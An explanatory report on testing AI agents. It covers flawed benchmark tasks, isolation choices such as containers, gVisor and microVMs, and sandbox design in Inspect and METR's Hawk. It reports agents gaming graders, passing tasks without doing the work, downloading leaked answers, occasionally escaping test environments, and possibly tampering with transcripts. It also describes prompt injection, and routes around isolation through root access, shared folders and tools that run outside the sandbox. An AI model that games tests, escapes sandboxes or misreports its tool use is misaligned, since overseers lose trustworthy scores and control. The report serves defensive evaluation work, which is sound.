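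Whichever explanation is correct, changing the wording can move a score as much as changing the model. Testers should therefore keep every server at a fixed version and publish the tool definitions with the results. They could also try several equally reasonable descriptions of each tool, much as Rabanser and colleagues reworded the agent's instructions.

### When the task is wrong

Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that 28 needed repair. Users had already filed more than 50 reports of defects within months of the benchmark's release, even though people and language models had reviewed the tasks beforehand and the developers had checked for ways to cheat.

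Language-model agents did much of the work of checking the tasks for defects. One agent gathered the evidence on a task, including its files, records of earlier runs and complaints from users. Another named the defect and proposed a repair. A third challenged that verdict and ran the reference solution to see whether it still passed. Human maintainers made the final decision. The agents' verdicts had a precision of 57% and a recall of 71% against the final list of repairs. Those figures are consistent with 35 flagged tasks, of which 20 needed repair, and 8 faulty tasks that the agents missed.

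In 57% of the faulty tasks, the tests and the instruction disagreed. One asked the agent to speed up a database query, and its tests rejected any run that altered the database file by even a byte, a condition that the instruction never mentioned. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website. And 29% allowed too little memory, disk space or time for a correct solution to finish reliably. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some tasks had several faults.)

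Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both the old and the repaired version. Scores rose by as much as 12 points. Five tasks accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total change. Agents had passed these tasks at most 15% of the time, but passed them more than half the time once the tests accepted valid solutions. The ranking hardly changed. Its correlation with the old ranking was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places.

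The old scores were good enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, since every agent faced the same broken tests. But they were poor evidence of how much terminal work an agent could do, or of which of two agents ranked next to each other was better. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs raised the scores of strong agents more. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs because some tests became stricter.

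Tests can also be too lenient, and users are less likely to complain about that. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating graders automatically, ran the official tests for 33 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks on 133 altered copies of the reference solutions. Some copies left out the last quarter of the script. The tests accepted 44 copies. Most of these still met every requirement, but 10, from 6 different tasks, did not.

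Princeton excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, for reasons listed in its *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Some tasks referred to dates in the past, which made the requested booking impossible. In others, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules that the benchmark was meant to test. For instance, the agent had to cancel a flight that the policy said it must not cancel.

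Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a similar error in τ²-bench. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of her other upcoming flights. The agent made all the right changes to the database and correctly told her the total was $708 ($402 plus $306), but the grader failed the run because the reply didn't contain "1628". Sierra's repairs to τ-bench drew on an audit by Amazon and on corrections from others, including Anthropic. Anthropic also competes on the benchmark, so it helps that the repairs are public.

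After a repair, old and new scores may no longer be comparable. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to tell testers what to do, as Marten explains in *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the announcement of that version:

| Part of the number that changes | What changed | What testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0 to 4.0) | The tasks, tools, data or resource limits | Run every agent again |
| Second (4.0 to 4.1) | The tests or the judge | Grade the old runs again |
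| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, or a fix that leaves agents' work unaffected | Keep the old scores |

Version 4.0 changed the time limits, repaired 19 tasks and removed 8, so testers had to run their agents again. Regrading old runs costs far less than doing new ones, if the tester kept the agents' work. Version numbers also make it easy to spot a bad comparison, such as a company setting its new model's score on 4.0 beside a rival's score on 3.0, which is a different test.

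### Success without the intended work

An agent can pass a well-designed task without the skill it is meant to test, sometimes because of how the tester ran it. In December 2025, Princeton withdrew all the results of one harness from its τ-bench leaderboard. The harness gave the model worked examples before each task, and according to *TAU-bench Airline*, some of these came from the test set, which in effect gave the agent some of the answers.

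Agents with web access can also find a test's answers online. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports two small corrections to the model's scores on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts. A better method of reading the transcripts found three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents working together, the new method found 11 such cases. Anthropic blocked the pages that leaked the answers and reran the questions. The agents still got 8 of the 11 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking every suspicious answer wrong can therefore penalize an agent for a shortcut it didn't need, so rerunning the question is fairer when the budget allows.

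Those corrections were tiny partly because Anthropic's earlier checks had already caught other cases. Without protection, the effect on the score can be large. SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects, so the fix is usually on the web. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded it in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network, except for the connection to the model. That works well for repairing code but rules out any task that needs the internet. For such tasks, testers can block known sources of answers, although new ones keep appearing. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks because their solutions had become public.

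The agent may also tamper with the tests or satisfy them without doing the task. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found that leading models could pass 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks, or 16%, without doing the work. The models had been looking for shortcuts, so the figure says how many graders are vulnerable and not how often agents exploit them in an ordinary test. (On a few occasions agents have even left the test environment, which is a failure of the sandbox more than of the grader.)

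*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls any run that passes without meeting the requirements an "unearned pass" and treats deliberate exploitation as a separate question. In one MCP-Atlas run, the agent's answer contained facts that appeared nowhere in the pages it had retrieved. The agent may have remembered or guessed them. Either way, it got credit for research it hadn't done, but nothing in the run showed that it intended to deceive the grader. An unearned pass makes the score equally wrong whether or not the agent cheated, but the difference matters to someone deciding whether to trust the agent.

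### Protecting the grader

The simplest protection is to keep the tests out of the agent's environment until the agent has finished, as Terminal-Bench does, so that it can't tailor its work to them. But the instruction must then state everything the tests check, and the Terminal-Bench audit shows how often it doesn't.

Even when tests are hidden, an agent can still tamper with its score if the grader runs something the agent made. The grader in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend their own code over many steps, treats that code as potentially hostile. It rebuilds the program from source instead of accepting a finished file from the agent's workspace. It keeps the expected outputs where the program can't read them, and it shuts down everything the agent left running before it computes the score. If the build fails or fewer tests run than planned, the agent gets zero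 for that step, so it can't benefit from blocking a test. The strongest protection is to run the grader on a separate machine and give it only the agent's finished work.

Graders need testing as much as agents do. Zhong and colleagues had one model look for ways to pass without doing the task, while another repaired the grader after each success. A third model confirmed that honest solutions still passed, since a grader could otherwise block every attack by rejecting every solution. On 77 terminal tasks, this process lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate from 39% to 17%.

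Some shortcuts will therefore get past any grader, so a person or a model has to read the transcripts. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the answers, then has Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript for answers taken from such sources. Confirmed cases are marked wrong. Reading transcripts also reveals correct work that was graded as a failure, as with the customer who heard the correct $708. Testers with little time should start with transcripts in which a weak agent passed a hard task or a strong agent failed an easy one.

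### Refusals

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of its runs, Fable 5 triggered a safety refusal, and the older Opus 4.8 took over the task. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did equally well on the other runs, Opus 4.8 scored about 18 points lower than Mythos 5 on the tasks it took over.

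The effect would have been much larger without a replacement. If each refusal had counted as a failure, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%, below Opus 4.8's own score, and a reader would have concluded that the newer model was worse at using a terminal. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, refusals are among the main remaining errors, even after two tasks were removed because of them.

Whether to count refusals depends on the question being asked, as with GDPx in the previous section. Either way, a score is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many runs ended in a refusal and what happened next. Sometimes no useful score is possible. ProgramBench, for example, requires agents to reconstruct a program from its compiled form. Anthropic reports a result for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, because Fable 5's safeguards block that task.

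## Why does a test run the tool calls in a sandbox, and how does the sandbox work?

An agent with a shell can delete files, install programs and send data to other machines, so testers run its tool calls in a sandbox, usually a container. Protection is the best-known reason for using a sandbox, but a test would need something like it even if every model were harmless.

### Reasons for a sandbox

In an agent test, the model writes commands one at a time, and they usually run before anyone has read them, whereas developers can normally review a program's commands before running it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* calls for sandboxing these commands because they come directly from the agent under test. Even a model with no bad aims of its own can be dangerous, because a web page or file can contain text that gets the agent to send off a password, an attack known as prompt injection.

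A sandbox also limits the damage from accidents. When AISI released the toolkit in August 2025, its main concern was accidental damage to infrastructure, although it was already testing whether agents could escape. An agent told to free up disk space, for example, might delete the wrong folder. If its tool calls run in a container, it deletes only a copy that the tester was going to discard.

Every run also needs the same starting state. Microsoft (2026) describes two colleagues who run the same evaluation on their own machines and get different scores. Some of the difference could be chance, but installed software, settings and leftover files can also change scores. A container starts from an image, a saved copy of a file system, so each run can begin with identical files. However, UK AISI warns that a name such as `python:3.12-bookworm` can refer to a different image once the publisher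 releases an update. Testers who want to compare scores from runs months apart should specify the image by its digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents.

Large tests run many tasks at once, and these must not affect one another. Suppose two agents on the same machine each start a web server on port 3000. The second server fails, although its agent did nothing wrong. In NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration*, every container gets its own network address, which prevents such collisions. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a further separation in Hawk, the system this nonprofit evaluator uses to run its tests. Hawk stops one run's containers from connecting to another's, so an agent can't copy a solution from a parallel attempt at the same task.

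Finally, if success depends on the end state, the state the agent leaves has to stay unchanged until the grader has examined it. For software repairs, NVIDIA keeps the container running after the agent stops, because the tests have to run on the files that the agent edited.

A harmless model would reduce the risk from untrusted commands, but it could still fall for a prompt injection or cause damage by accident. Even if the model could not be tricked and never made mistakes, each test run would still need a fixed starting state, separation from other runs and an end state to grade.

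The sandbox a test needs depends as much on the tools as on the model. In the refund example, the four tools reach only the shop's database, so a copy of the database that the harness discards after each run would be a sufficient sandbox. An agent with a shell can run almost any command, so all five reasons for a sandbox apply in full.

### From the model's request to the returned text

AISI released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. AISI reports that METR builds its evaluation platform on Inspect, and that Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for safety risks, switched from its internal framework to Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo said that features such as secure sandboxes would have taken it months to build.

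An Inspect test normally runs in three places. The model runs on its provider's servers. Inspect, which contains the harness, runs on the tester's machine or server and sends commands to the sandbox, a third environment. Inspect also passes messages between the model and the sandbox, so nothing in the sandbox has to contact the model.

UK AISI illustrates this with a very small task. The question is whether the current directory contains a file named `bar.txt`, and the correct answer is "Yes". The agent has one tool, `list_files`, which takes the name of a directory. A typical run would go like this:

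1. The model receives the question and the tool's definition. It requests `list_files` with the argument `.`, which stands for the current directory.
2. Inspect calls a Python function on the tester's machine.
3. That function calls `sandbox().exec(["ls", "."])`, which asks the sandbox to run `ls`, the standard command for listing files.
4. Docker, the program that manages the container, runs `ls` there. The command prints `bar.txt`.
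5. The printed text goes back to the Python function, along with a flag for whether the command succeeded. The function returns the text. If the directory had not existed, it would have raised an error containing the message from `ls`.
6. Inspect adds the text to the conversation and calls the model again, and the model answers "Yes".

The agent can choose the directory but not the command, because the tool's author wrote `ls` into the function. Inspect's standard `bash` tool also uses the sandbox, but there the model writes the entire command.

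`list_files` calls `sandbox()`, which returns whichever environment the tester has chosen, so the same tool works with Docker, a cloud service or a virtual machine. A tester who decides that a container is too weak for a particular model can often switch to stronger isolation without rewriting the tools.

### Setup, grading and cleanup

AISI's *Sandboxes* explains that Inspect builds or downloads an image only once for each configuration, before the first run, because this step is slow. At the start of each run, Inspect creates a new container, even if many tasks share one configuration. It then copies in the task's files and runs a setup script if the task has one. In the example, Inspect writes a `bar.txt` file that contains "hello".

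Some tasks need several containers. In a security test, the agent might work in one container and attack another, named `victim` in the configuration. The tester can put a secret file only in `victim`, so the agent has to break in to read it.

The grader in the file-listing example checks only whether the answer includes "Yes". A model could pass by guessing, without making a tool call, so the example demonstrates the software better than it measures skill. A grader can also use the sandbox. If the task were to create `bar.txt`, the grader could read the file from the container after the agent stopped.

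Graders sometimes need files that the agent must never access, such as hidden tests. In Hawk, a task can keep these files in a separate container with no network connection. The harness can still access them because it reaches every container through Kubernetes, the system that manages the containers, rather than over the containers' own network. METR uses this Kubernetes access for both setup and scoring.

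After grading, Inspect deletes the container along with its network. A second cleanup at the end of the evaluation removes anything an interruption left behind. The tester can switch cleanup off and open a shell in the container, which helps when it isn't clear from the transcript why an agent failed.

Copying files into the container is safer than sharing a folder with it. By default, Inspect blocks Docker containers from writing to any folder on the tester's machine. UK AISI points out that an agent that can write to even one such folder might rewrite the configuration file that sets up later sandboxes, giving future runs more privileges than the tester intended.

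### Sandboxes inside other environments

The evaluation process often runs in its own container, and the sandboxes can be inside that container or separate from it.

According to METR's *Inspect Hawk*, Hawk runs each evaluation in its own pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs one or more containers) and runs the sandboxes in separate pods. METR trusts the evaluation's pod, which makes all the calls to the model, and treats the sandboxes as untrusted. The sandboxes contain neither an API key for the model nor the address through which Hawk reaches it.

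The simplest way to run the agent's commands alongside Inspect is the `local` setting, which puts them in the same file system. AISI advises using it only when the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox. That outer sandbox protects the tester's machine, but it can't protect Inspect from the agent, which may be able to reach the test's files and results. Parallel runs also share a file system. The setting is fine for trying out a new task but a poor basis for a published score.

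NVIDIA distinguishes between isolating the whole evaluation, each benchmark and each task. SWE-bench needs a separate environment for each task because its tasks come from different software projects at different points in their history, so each task has its own image. NVIDIA's example configuration runs 16 task sandboxes at once, four on each of four machines.

### What stays outside the sandbox

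When a sandbox is turned on, a tool's Python code still runs in the evaluation process. In `list_files`, only the `ls` command runs in the container. If the tool's author had used Python's own function for listing a directory, the tool would list a directory on the tester's machine. The model would probably answer "No", because `bar.txt` exists only in the container, and the grader would mark a reasonable answer wrong. The agent could also browse the names of the tester's files. Anyone who writes a custom tool therefore has to check that each risky step goes through the `sandbox()` interface.

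Web search is easier to overlook. Inspect's `web_search` tool still works after a tester removes a container's network access with the setting `network_mode: none`. AISI's *inspect ai.tool* explains that the search uses either the model provider's own service or an outside one, such as Tavily, Google or Exa. None of that traffic passes through the container. Code that a provider runs on the model's behalf also runs outside the container, on the provider's machines.

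Internet access matters whenever a test's answers are online. In Liu and Han's early runs, models downloaded existing fixes for SWE-bench tasks. If a tester cut off only the container's network, an agent with a search tool could still find at least a description of the fix. To run the test offline, the tester has to remove the search tool as well.

A tester can also restore the container's network access by mistake. Inspect turns network access off in the configuration it generates, but a tester's own configuration file completely replaces the generated one. If the tester's file sets a memory limit but leaves out the network setting, for example, Docker's default applies, which allows internet access.

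The agent can also influence the text that comes back from the sandbox. A grader may read a file from the container that the agent has written, and if the grader is a language model, the file could contain instructions for it. AISI is also considering the possibility that agents will use such text to attack Inspect's own code.

### Errors for the model and errors that end the run

Some failures are part of the task, while others are infrastructure errors. An agent that gets "permission denied" can try another file, and how well it recovers is part of its skill. Inspect separates the two kinds by treating a documented list of errors as expected and all others as unexpected. The table is based on UK AISI's *Custom Tools* and, for the size limits, on its newer sandboxing documentation.

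| What happens | What Inspect does by default |
|---|---|
| A command runs past its time limit | Reports an error to the model and continues the run |
| A command or file requires a permission that the agent lacks | Reports an error to the model and continues the run |
| A tool tries to read a file larger than 100 megabytes | Reports an error to the model and continues the run |
| A command prints more than 10 megabytes | Keeps only the end of the output and reports success |
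| The connection to the container breaks | Ends the run with an error |

The size limits exist because a command that prints forever could otherwise use up the memory of the evaluation process. Inspect also shortens most tool results to 16 kilobytes before they reach the model, unless the tester or the tool's author sets another limit. A listing of two thousand files could exceed 16 kilobytes. The 10-megabyte limit therefore mostly affects the code of tools and graders. If a grader runs a command that prints a large table of test results, it may receive only the end of the table and no warning. UK AISI recommends writing large outputs to a file and reading that file, because reading a file over the limit at least produces an error.

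Inspect doesn't score a run that ends in an error. By default, one such error also stops the whole evaluation, but the completed runs stay in the log and the tester can resume from there. According to AISI's *Handling Errors*, the tester can instead tolerate a certain number or share of errors, repeat the affected runs, or have the grader score what the agent did before the error.

Whether a test counts runs that end in an error as failures can change the success rate. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completing 54 and failing 36, while the other 10 runs end in an error. Leaving out those 10 gives a success rate of 54 out of 90, or 60%, while counting them as failures gives 54%. The 60% figure is fairer if an unreliable network caused the errors, but 54% is fairer if the agent caused them, for example by starting so many processes that the container stopped responding.

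Repeating the runs would also give about 60% if the agent did as well on the repeats as on the rest. But AISI warns that repeats can skew a score, because tasks that trigger a bug in the agent get extra attempts and so a better chance of success. AISI advises testers to compare the repeated runs with the rest before trusting the total.

Timeouts are hard to classify because a slow program and a broken sandbox can look the same from outside. Inspect now lets each type of sandbox report why a command timed out, though not every type does. With Docker, one timer runs inside the container and stops the command at its time limit. A second timer outside the container measures how long Inspect has waited for Docker to respond. If a grader gives the agent's program 30 seconds and the inner timer expires, the program was too slow, and the grader can fairly mark it wrong. If only the outer timer expires,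 the sandbox may be at fault, and the run should end in an error. Before this feature, graders that marked slow programs wrong did so for every timeout, so some older scores probably count sandbox failures as wrong answers.

Inspect can also repeat a single command when a sandbox doesn't respond. If the shop's refund tool ran as a command in the container, it could issue the refund but the confirmation could get lost, and Inspect would run the command again. The database would then contain two refunds, and a grader that compares it with the target state would fail an agent that made one correct call. Tool authors can switch off these repeats, and should do so for any command that is unsafe to run twice.

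### Running the whole agent in the sandbox

Claude Code and Codex CLI are ready-made coding agents with their own harness and tools, and they normally run on the same machine as the files they edit. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE*, a package that makes these agents available in Inspect, runs the whole program inside the sandbox. A tester could instead rebuild the agents' tools so that each command went through Inspect, but the result would no longer be the product that people use.

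The model runs outside the container, so the agent needs a connection to it. AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes a small relay program, called a proxy, that runs in the container at a local address. The agent sends its requests there as if it were contacting OpenAI or Anthropic. The proxy passes them to Inspect, which calls the model with an API key that never enters the container and sends back the response. This works even if the container has no network access. It is safer than giving the container internet access and the key, because the agent could then look up answers and read the key.

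The relay can make the agent behave a little differently from the commercial product. For example, Claude Code normally sends some background work to a smaller model, but under Inspect that work goes to the model being tested unless the tester arranges otherwise. Inspect also ignores the agent's settings for temperature, output length and reasoning effort, because the agent's developers usually chose them for a different model. Testers who want results close to the product's can pass these settings through.

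Tools that run outside the sandbox need separate permission. By default, the relay withholds web search and code execution that run at the provider, but AISI notes that most of the agents in Inspect SWE turn web search back on. A tester who runs one of these agents in a container without network access may therefore wrongly believe that the test is offline.

A tester can also give the agent a custom tool that runs outside the container, such as a search of a private database. Inspect runs a call to this tool only if the model requested exactly that call, and only once per request, so another program in the container can't use the tool by itself. This check doesn't work for every agent. With most current GPT models, Codex CLI has the model write a short script that calls the tools. Inspect then finds no matching request and blocks the calls, unless the tester turns the check off.

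When an agent runs its own tools, the greatest drawback for a tester is a less reliable record. If Inspect carries out the tool calls, it records each call and result itself. Otherwise, it records only the exchanges with the model, and the tool results in those exchanges are whatever the agent's program reported. AISI calls this transcript "the agent's own account of its tool use". A grader that examines the final files would still work, but a reviewer who searches transcripts for shortcuts could miss one. For models that might tamper with evidence, AISI recommends an agent whose tools Inspect runs.

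Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar choice for a commercial service that runs agents for customers. The company first put the harness, the session log and the sandbox in one container. This was simple and let the agent edit files directly, but if the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers could not tell a harness bug from a lost network packet or a failed container. Credentials were also in the same container as the code that Claude wrote, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read them.

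Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container. The model could start before a container was ready, which cut the median delay before the first piece of output by about 60%. If a container stops working, the harness now reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can request a new container.

Replacing a failed container suits customers better than testers. The replacement starts from the original setup, so any work that existed only in the old container is lost, and the agent has to notice the loss and redo the work. Most customers would prefer that to losing the session. In a test, though, an equipment failure would make the task harder for one agent than for the others, so it is better to end the run with an error and start again.

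## How strong should the isolation be, and what does it cost?

An ordinary container shares a kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on. Whenever a program opens a file, starts another program or sends data, it makes a request to the kernel, called a system call. The kernel restricts what the programs in a container can see and use, but it still handles all their system calls itself. An agent that found an exploitable bug in one of those calls could take over the host machine and every other sandbox on it. Stronger isolation puts a layer between the agent's code and the host's kernel, but this slows programs down, uses more memory or stops some programs from working.

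### From containers to separate machines

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel in front of the real one. This second kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program. It answers the agent's system calls itself and makes only a few restricted calls to the host. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, counted 211 system calls that the Sentry offered to programs and only 55 that it used itself. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, an attacker would have to break both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code.

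A virtual machine gives the agent's code its own complete kernel, and a hypervisor controls that kernel's access to the hardware. A full virtual machine, such as one run by QEMU, imitates a whole computer, including outdated devices, so it can run almost any operating system. A microVM is a smaller virtual machine that leaves out most of this imitated hardware. Amazon's Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU has more than 1.4 million (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020, *Firecracker*). Less code should mean fewer bugs for an attacker to find. Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine, so testers can keep using their container images. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for Kubernetes, describes gVisor and Kata as the two mature options for agents that execute code they have written.

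Separate hardware gives the agent's code a physical machine that runs nothing else. An agent that escapes can then reach only that machine and whatever its network connects to. Separate hardware also protects against side-channel attacks, in which one program infers another's data from small effects on the processor they share. gVisor doesn't prevent these attacks, and a virtual machine does only if the host or the hardware has extra protection.

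The table's measurements for containers and gVisor come from Young and colleagues, and those for virtual machines come from Agache and colleagues. The last row is a rough estimate.

| Isolation | Start-up | Extra memory | Speed | Cannot host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | 1.01 s, including removal | Almost none | Simple system calls about a third slower than without a container | Anything that needs its own kernel, such as Windows |
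| gVisor | 1.12 to 1.18 s, including removal | About 15 MB | Simple system calls at least 2.2 times slower than in a container, large downloads 2.8 times | Programs that use kernel features gVisor lacks |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Under 0.125 s, boot only | About 3 MB, plus the guest's kernel | 13,000 small disk reads per second, where the hardware manages 340,000; a third of the network speed | Windows, graphics processors (GPUs) |
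| Full virtual machine (QEMU) | Usually seconds | About 131 MB, plus the guest's operating system | Large disk reads close to hardware speed; about half the network speed | Very little |
| Separate hardware | Minutes, if the tester reinstalls the system | A whole machine | No penalty | Only what the hardware itself can't run |

The startup times for the microVM and the container measure different things, so the microVM's eightfold advantage is not a fair comparison. The container's one-second figure includes Docker's own work, which gVisor's *Performance Guide* identifies as most of the delay, while Firecracker's figure covers only the boot of a minimal kernel. When Agache and colleagues used Ubuntu's standard kernel instead, the boot took another 0.9 seconds. QEMU with a minimal kernel was only about 0.05 seconds slower than Firecracker, so most of a full virtual machine's slow start comes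 from the operating system inside it.

The measurements are also six or seven years old. gVisor has since changed its default way of intercepting system calls, and Agache and colleagues expected to raise Firecracker's disk limit, so current penalties may well be smaller.

Some of the slowdowns are large as ratios but small in absolute time. In the 2019 test, opening and closing a file stored outside the sandbox took 216 times as long under gVisor as in a container, but that was only half a millisecond. A program that opened 10,000 such files would lose about five seconds. Pure computation doesn't slow down, because gVisor runs the program's instructions directly on the processor. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20% to 40% to the time for reading files in sequence. The agents'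 models took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly have noticed the added time.

A slower sandbox delays a run more when tool calls take up a larger share of its time. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), code execution took 2.3% of the total time for a DeepSeek model, so doubling the execution time would have made those runs about 2% longer. An agent that compiles a large program spends far more of its time waiting for tools, and a slower sandbox could make it time out on a task it would otherwise have completed.

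### Software that stops working

Compatibility is often a bigger problem than speed. Tan, Liu and Chen, engineers at Tencent, run millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. They compared gVisor with ordinary containers more than 74,000 times, traced failures in about 1.7% of the test cases to gVisor, and then fixed them. At that rate, a benchmark of 500 tasks would include eight or nine that no agent could complete, which is about as large as the chance variation between two runs of SWE-bench Verified.

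At the software company GitLab, only about 60% of automated jobs succeeded under gVisor at the beginning of February, according to its *gVisor Runner Pipeline Failures* (2026). After three compatibility fixes, 88.4% succeeded, and the remaining failures were unrelated to gVisor. These jobs were ordinary software tests with no agent involved. If agents had been working in the same environment, a grader could easily have blamed them for the failures. Testers can guard against this by running every reference solution in both an ordinary container and the stronger sandbox before any agent attempts the tasks.

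METR's *Isolation Levels* sets out what breaks in Hawk, its system for running evaluations. Hawk has a standard level, usually an ordinary container, and a strict level, which uses either gVisor or a microVM on the Nitro hypervisor from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Testers can also choose Kata. Most tasks run at the strict level without changes, but there are exceptions:

- None of Hawk's stronger options gives a task access to a GPU. AWS likewise rules out graphics and accelerators for Firecracker. The limit doesn't apply to gVisor in general, since Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* recommends it for GPU work.
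- Programs built for 32-bit processors fail on Kata and, unless the tester changes a setting, on Nitro.
- The Chromium browser normally builds a sandbox of its own, which fails inside a Nitro microVM. The tester has to switch off the browser's sandbox or use gVisor.
- A Nitro microVM can't exceed its assigned processor time and memory, even briefly.

On its two more restrictive networks, Kata also slows down scripts that start many programs. On half a processor, a loop could start about 35 programs a second, compared with 410 on the open network. A build that starts 5,000 small programs one after another would spend 143 seconds starting them instead of 12. The delay occurs because each program on the restrictive networks has to wait until the system has recorded its start, which gives a better record of what the agent did. The open network uses the same virtual machine, so the virtual machine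 isn't the cause.

If a task needs a GPU, METR lets the tester make an exception at the strict level and run that part of the task in an ordinary container. To compensate, METR suggests blocking internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval of tool calls or using dedicated machines. Without an exception, Hawk refuses to start a run if it can't apply all the strict controls. Refusing is inconvenient, but it is better than silently switching to weaker isolation, which the tester would discover only after something had gone wrong.

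### Tools, host and network

A strong barrier around the host does nothing to stop an agent from attacking someone else's website over an open internet connection. AISI therefore classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the agent from escaping to the machine underneath or damaging it. Network isolation controls which other systems it can contact. Here is how the axes might apply to three tasks:

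| Task | Tooling | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve word problems with a calculator | Arithmetic only | No sandbox needed | None |
| Repair a software project | Shell and text editor | Container, or gVisor if the machine also does other work | None, or a short list of sites |
| Break into a test server | Shell and attack software | Virtual machine, on separate hardware if the stakes are high | The test server only |

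A calculator tool is safe only if its code accepts nothing but numbers and arithmetic signs. If the code passes the model's text to Python's `eval`, which evaluates any Python expression, the agent could read files on the tester's machine. The calculator would then need the same host isolation as a shell. Starting a new container for every calculation would be slow, though. *Sandlock* (2026) points out that container setup is out of proportion to a 50-millisecond Python call. Its alternative restricts a single process directly and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. The process still shares the host's kernel, so this suits small, quick calls better than long tasks with a capable agent.

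For the software repair, the network deserves more thought than the host, because the agent has no reason to attack the kernel but may find the finished fix online. With Hawk, a tester can allow only named sites, such as the two that supply Python packages. The agent could still download the fix from a package site, because the latest version of the software may already contain it. Cutting off the network and installing every package in advance is safer when the task permits it.

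A test that asks an agent to break into a server needs the strongest host isolation, because the task takes the same skills as an escape. For high-risk evaluations, AISI offers a plugin for Proxmox, which manages full virtual machines. The agent's machine can't be fully offline because it has to reach its target, but an internal network can connect the two and nothing else. METR also advises leaving out web search and other tools that run on the model provider's servers.

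Many testers also run the agent's commands under an ordinary user account instead of root, the administrator account. That prevents some accidents, but UK AISI warns against relying on it to contain an adversarial model, because a capable one may become root inside its container. An unpatched bug or a badly configured program could be enough. It is safer to assume that the agent will become root and to limit what root can do, and many tasks need root to install software anyway. At its strict level, METR allows the agent to be root but removes most of root's usual powers, and a non-root account is optional.

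Shared folders can undo even strong isolation, because an agent doesn't need a kernel bug to use a folder the tester has shared with it. An agent with write access could rewrite the configuration of later sandboxes. It could also replace a folder with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, and a later run that shares the same folder might then expose private files from the host. Inspect blocks writable host folders for these reasons, and allows read-only ones if the installed software can enforce the restriction. Its check covers only shared folders, so a container with special privileges, or with access to the connection programs use to control Docker, can still reach the host.

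### When does start-up time matter?

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so five runs of each make 330 runs. If a run takes 40 minutes, they add up to 220 sandbox-hours. With 32 sandboxes in parallel, the test takes about 7 hours. In general:

duration = number of runs × (start-up time + length of a run) / sandboxes in parallel

The table applies this to the 330 long runs and to 10,000 runs of 20 seconds each, again with 32 in parallel.

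| Start-up time | 330 runs of 40 minutes | 10,000 runs of 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220 sandbox-hours, 6.9 hours in all | 56 sandbox-hours, 1.7 hours in all |
| 1 second | 220 sandbox-hours, 6.9 hours in all | 58 sandbox-hours, 1.8 hours in all |
| 1 minute | 226 sandbox-hours, 7.0 hours in all | 222 sandbox-hours, 6.9 hours in all |

A sandbox that takes a minute to start adds only 2.5% to a 40-minute run, but it quadruples the total time of a 20-second run. Short runs are common when a benchmark tests single tool calls, or when a tester runs thousands of graders after the agents have finished.

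The kind of isolation rarely explains a delay of a minute. Young and colleagues measured a difference of at most 0.17 seconds between a container and gVisor, which adds up to less than a minute over 10,000 runs with 32 in parallel. Most long delays come from fetching or building the image, which can be several gigabytes.

### Images, snapshots and spare sandboxes

Building every image before the test begins removes much of the delay. Benchmarks made from many software projects need a lot of images, and *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports managing more than 25,000. In Inspect, a tester can require that all images already be on the machine. If one is missing, the evaluation stops before the first run instead of halfway through. Tests can then also run on machines with no internet connection.

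Images still have to reach the machines that run them. Many images share parts, such as the same version of Linux, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a system that reuses these parts and keeps copies on each machine. *LEGO-RL* (2026) streams pieces of an image as the sandbox needs them, so work can begin before the whole image has arrived. It reports that setting up a sandbox takes little time on average but occasionally much longer. One slow setup can delay the whole test, because the test isn't finished until every run is.

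Another option is to use a single general image for every task and have the agent install whatever else it needs. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* uses a 1.1-gigabyte image this way, which saves a great deal of storage. This has serious drawbacks for a benchmark, because each run needs a source of packages and takes time to install them, and runs a month apart may get different versions.

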